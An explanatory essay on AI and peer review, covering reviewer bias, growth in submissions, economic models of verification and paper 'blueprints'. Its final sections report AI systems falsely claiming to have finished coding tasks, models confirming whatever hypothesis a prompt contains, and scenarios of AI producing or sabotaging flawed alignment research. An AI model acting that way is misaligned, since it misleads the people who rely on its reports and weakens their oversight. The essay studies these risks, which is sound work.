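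Some evidence also suggests that AI reviewers judge style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 favoured writing associated with native English speakers by 6.8 to 1, and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 2.2 to 1. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones on matched topics. People with graduate training in computer science, who were not told who wrote the papers, preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools can also be misled.

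Human reviewers have biases too, and their decisions are far from consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. An AI reviewer could easily be more consistent. But an author whose paper is rejected by one committee can try another whose members have different tastes. If every conference and preprint server relied on the same few models, a good paper that those models rated poorly could be rejected everywhere.

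Google's researchers suggest a separate archive that would post only papers an AI agent had approved after several rounds of review and reply. Authors could still publish elsewhere, so a wrong rejection would do limited harm. Nobody appears to have tried this. A fair test would need experts to read a random sample of the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones.

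## Whether the volume of AI text weakens human checking of AI claims

There is good evidence that human checkers have more to read and can judge less of it at a glance, but very little evidence on whether they have become worse at finding mistakes. Researchers have counted how many planted errors AI reviewers catch, but nobody seems to have compared what human reviewers miss now with what they missed before LLMs.

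| What would show a loss of checking ability | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Checkers miss more errors in each paper | No before-and-after comparison |
| Checkers spend less time on each paper | Reviewers' own estimates, the latest from 2016 |
| More important claims go unread | Only indirect signs, such as how often people decline to review |

Reviewers approved NeurIPS papers that contained fabricated references. But such references were rare before LLMs, so this is evidence of a new kind of error and doesn't show that reviewers have become less careful. US patent examiners must review more applications than before, mainly because of management decisions.

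Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, collects several of the indirect signs. Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, while Springer Nature's total rose by over 30% to 3.1 million. In one large submission system, review invitations more than doubled over eight years, and the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. People were therefore probably agreeing to at least as many reviews as before, but editors had to send about twice as many invitations for each acceptance. The reluctance predates LLMs. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

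### More papers, and complex prose that means less

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is a study of 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often the two versions used each word. They then looked for the LLM's vocabulary in later abstracts, and counted an author as an LLM user from the author's first flagged paper onwards. They left out core AI research, which was growing fast for other reasons. They compared each user's output before and after the first flagged paper with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of LLM use.

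Output per LLM user rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. It rose most for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern makes sense if LLMs save the most work for people writing in a second language. Total output grows by less because not every author uses LLMs. If a quarter of authors used them and each posted 36% more papers, a server would receive 9% more.

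LLMs may not have caused the whole increase. Authors count as "users" only once they post a paper, and people post more in busy periods, so the recorded start of LLM use will often fall at the beginning of a productive spell. Early adopters may also be more ambitious than their colleagues. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also searched only abstracts, could not tell which co-author had used an LLM, and probably missed authors who heavily edited its text. Their data end before much more capable models arrived, so the effects may be larger now.

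The second finding concerns the quick look that editors take before deciding what to send out for review. Kusumegi and colleagues scored how complex each abstract was with a standard readability formula:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34. One with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12, and the lower score means it is harder to read. As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

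Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared for promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it doesn't depend on how long journals take to publish. But the complexity formula only measures long words and sentences, which is not quite the same as polish, and reviewers may have marked some papers down because they sounded machine-written.

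An editor who knew which papers an LLM had helped to write could still use a reversed signal. But few authors disclose LLM use, so most editors see a mixture in which complex prose sometimes points to a better paper and sometimes to a worse one. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes much the same difficulty in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026). She says AI gives articles a gloss that makes them sound better, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

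### Reviewers under load and with AI advice

Other editors complain mostly about the number of submissions. Journal editors in applied linguistics and writing studies said at recent conferences that their submissions had doubled or tripled in a year, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026). Some authors now return all the requested revisions after one evening, and the editors still have to read them. In Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Keeping a Human in the Loop* (2026), Roy Perlis, who edits the medical journal JAMA+ AI, reports more submissions, more bad ones and more complex ones, and says academics are less willing to review.

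These accounts agree with one another and with the publishers' figures. But they come from people with a grievance, and none includes a count of errors that got through.

An experiment could test whether volume weakens checking by giving some reviewers more to review than others and counting the planted errors each group missed. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. ICML's randomised trial compared two rules on LLM use and measured scores and decisions, but not how many errors reviewers caught.

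There is slightly more evidence on AI advice. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT made it easier for reviewers to summarise papers and express their judgements, but didn't reduce the total time a review took because they had to check what it had written. Researchers seem to have a similar experience in their own work. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output, though most still saved time overall.

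*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Fifty students from one laboratory will each write a review, which the researchers will lock before showing AI feedback to one group. The other group will continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers will compare how many major problems each group finds, how many false ones it adds, and how often people change a correct judgement to a wrong one. If each group has about 25 people, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Students may also respond to AI advice differently from experienced reviewers.

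Mathijs de Vaan, who co-wrote the *Science* study, wants to find out whether LLMs can identify the more rigorous papers, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). If they can, editors could use LLM assessments in place of the clues they used to get from the prose.

### How cheaper writing could reduce verified knowledge

Economists have begun to model how peer review changes when papers become easier to produce. In a model by Bergstrom and Gross, which Achim cites, extra submissions make reviewing less accurate, and less accurate reviewing encourages more submissions. Achim describes a different problem, which would arise even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

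Achim's model has researchers, an editor and reviewers. Each researcher knows how good their own work is and chooses how ambitious to make a project. The editor can see a project's ambition but not its quality, and announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine projects at each level of ambition. Reviewers are volunteers who offer more hours when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge. "Verified knowledge" is the total scientific value that review is expected to establish.

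Ambitious projects used to help the editor tell researchers apart, because weak researchers found them costly to imitate. Imitation doesn't pay as long as, for a weak researcher,

extra value of the review that ambitious work receives ≤ extra cost of producing ambitious work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak researcher would spend up to four extra weeks to get this review instead of the usual one. If an ambitious paper takes five weeks longer to produce, the researcher won't attempt it. If an LLM cuts those five weeks to one, imitating an ambitious paper becomes worthwhile. The editor could demand four times as much extra material, so that imitation takes four weeks, but reviewers would have to examine it all. Alternatively, the editor could make the two kinds of review more alike, until the difference was worth only one week of the researcher's effort. Strong papers would then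 get less scrutiny than they deserve and weak ones more.

Achim proves that as production costs approach zero, maintaining any fixed difference of this kind eventually takes more reviewer time than any budget allows. Beyond some point, a given number of reviewing hours therefore yields less verified knowledge, or at best no more, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. Reviewers also offer fewer hours because each one achieves less, which adds to the loss. In a simple version of the model where 1% more reviewing time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge, this drop in hours would raise an initial loss of 3% to about 4%.

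The result depends on the editor being unable to observe quality. If the editor could observe it, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. The decline can also level off, because at some point the editor may start treating all researchers alike instead of trying to distinguish between them. Even if the decline continues, society is not necessarily worse off overall, since researchers save time and money on every paper.

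Two of the other assumptions are open to doubt. Achim assumes that AI makes papers cheaper to produce but leaves the cost of reviewing them unchanged, although some AI reviewers already catch most planted errors for less than a dollar a paper. The model also assumes that weak researchers want thorough reviews because they value whatever a review establishes, but a paper mill's customer would much prefer a careless review. Because the model contains no data, it shows how cheaper writing could reduce verified knowledge, but not that it has.

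Achim considers four remedies:

- Editors could get better information before review, such as reliable evidence about a study's methods.
- Software could check calculations, code and formal proofs, leaving reviewers more time for novelty and significance.
- Journals could charge fees that rise with a project's ambition.
- Authors could pay for the reviewing time they use.

A flat fee would not help the editor sort papers, because authors would pay the same amount for an honest, modest paper as for an imitation of an ambitious one. Most journal fees are flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143. Any fee is harder on researchers with little funding. Paying reviewers by the hour rewards time spent rather than care.

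### Making papers easier to check

Ma proposes changing the format of papers so that each reader has less reasoning to reconstruct. Alongside the usual text, authors would publish a "blueprint", a diagram whose boxes hold claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions and open questions. Labelled arrows would show which boxes support or contradict others. The idea comes from a tool mathematicians use to divide a long Lean proof into short pieces that different people can work on.

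A paper on a depression drug, for instance, might have one box for the claim that the drug works, one for the trial result, and one for the assumption that patients who dropped out resembled those who stayed. A statistician could question the assumption by attaching a "risk" to that box, without reading the rest. Software could flag a claim with no evidence attached. Several reviewers could work on different parts at once.

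Ma presents blueprints as a way to rebalance the effort of generating and verifying papers. But he also expects AI agents to do much of the author's extra work, so blueprints would not restore effort as a filter. They would have to help by making checking faster, which makes them an example of the better verification technology in Achim's model. Ma concedes that an LLM could write a plausible blueprint for a worthless paper, though a reviewer might find contradictions in it sooner. Authors could also hide the difficult step of an argument inside one vague box. Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time.

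### Do experts need to read it all?

The volume of AI text may matter much less than these arguments suggest. Experts have never read most of the record, and bad papers don't mislead anyone if they go unread. Scientific publishing grew by about 4% to 6% a year through much of the twentieth century, according to an estimate that Achim cites, and growth of 5% multiplies annual output about 130 times in a century. Reading speeds didn't keep pace, so researchers specialised, followed journals and colleagues they trusted, and used citations to find other work.

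On this view, checking fails only if important claims stop reaching competent readers, and there are signs that they still do reach them. Specialists found the most significant of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts within days. LLMs may even help readers find good work. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, comparing readers who came from Bing with those who came from Google, before and after Bing added an AI chat tool in February 2023. Bing's readers began to open books 26.3% more often, and to open papers that were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Authors who used LLMs also cited somewhat newer and less prominent work. Both findings are the opposite of what would be expected if AI tools were pushing everyone towards the same famous papers.

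Reputation also remains useful, because researchers with a good name can lose it by publishing nonsense. But Kusumegi and colleagues point out that if editors can no longer judge by the writing, they may rely more on authors' names and institutions. That would hurt the newcomers and non-native English speakers whom LLMs have helped most. Ranking also depends on somebody reading a paper before anyone else has cited it, usually a peer reviewer.

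The argument works best for readers who can choose what to read. A patent examiner cannot dismiss a document just because nobody cites it, since even an obscure web page can defeat a claim. Someone writing a systematic review has to include every study that meets the protocol. Moderators and editors have to look at a submission before anyone can rank it. Chatbots also pick up text that no expert would have chosen, as happened with the invented disease bixonimania.

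### When AI systems write the research used to judge them

Ordinary science can tolerate much unchecked error because later experiments tend to expose it. This is less true of AI alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what people intend. AI agents already do some of this research, and many people hope they will do most of it. People would then have to decide whether a new AI system was safe by reading studies that other AI systems wrote.

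Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if none of the AI systems is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Deciding whether a model's good behaviour in a test means it will behave well in use is a fuzzy task on which human judgement may be consistently wrong.

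Training could make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward an AI system for work that human judges approve of, it will learn to avoid the mistakes judges notice and may keep making those they miss. It may also make mistakes unlike a person's. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that researchers are looking for deception. AI agents also produce a lot of research, so reviewers may rush.

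Reviewers can reach the wrong conclusion even if every study is sound, because the studies may share a weakness. As an invented example, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on one assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that it is wrong and the studies are worthless, the risk is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share more weaknesses than human-written ones, because the AI agents writing them share training data and often the same underlying model.

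John Wentworth made a related argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* in early 2025. Control research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm even if they try to. Wentworth thinks a more likely route to disaster is "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In his scenario, a company asks an early but capable AI system how to align a far more powerful one. The system proposes a solution that doesn't work, and the company builds the more powerful system because it can't tell. He compares this to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which look convincing to anyone who has never seen a real one. The alignment solution is harder to check than the pictures, because nobody can safely test it on a superintelligent system that doesn't exist yet.

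In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on control, accepted much of this as a fair account of its limitations. He still thought that preventing sabotage by early AI systems deserved a substantial share of safety research. Wentworth replied some eight months later that they had found their real disagreement, which was over how likely and how hard to fix such sabotage is, but that neither had argued it through. Abram Demski found Wentworth's scenario plausible in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*

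Another commenter asked whether people would notice bad work by testing the same AI systems on problems with checkable answers. The reply was that a system could make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment, because training rewards correct answers only where people can check them, and persuasive ones elsewhere. AI has since made its most impressive advances in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof. That fits the prediction about checkable fields but doesn't establish that the same systems produce slop in alignment.

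Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which describes two ways to evaluate AI-written research. People can judge the work itself with help from AI systems, or they can study the system that produced it to learn whether its good performance on checkable tasks carries over to others. Neither is certain to be enough. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that AI help would enable average online gig workers to judge new research in string theory. But he thinks careful experiments on AI systems' behaviour could be extremely informative if the systems are not scheming.

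He would therefore start with alignment research that produces measurable results and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. In a similar effort, Anthropic researchers set AI agents to work on ten well-known failures, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and gave each failure a numerical score. A score makes checking much easier, provided it measures what people care about. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader points out that companies can measure AI capabilities by revenue, whereas alignment has no such outside measure and people may not get a second chance after a mistake.

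Optimists also argue that checking is usually easier than producing, and that AI can do part of it. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptography preprint that claimed a major advance in very short proofs that a computation is correct. The researchers had an AI model review the preprint, check its own review for invented faults, and then revise it. The model found a fatal flaw that human reviewers had missed. The preprint's definition required a property to hold always, but its construction guaranteed it only with high probability. In another case, a model found an error in a proof that its human co-authors had already accepted.

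These are strong examples, but both concern mathematics, where people could confirm the flaw once they knew where to look. Woodruff and colleagues also found that their models tended to support whatever hypothesis the prompt contained, so a model asked to confirm that a system is safe might well do so even if it isn't. AI help also depends on the system reporting its own work honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

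Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to measure how well people can check AI-written research. In one, non-experts would judge difficult work with AI assistance, and experts who know the right answers would mark their judgements. In another, one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use AI to look for them. The experimenters could then directly count the errors the second team missed.
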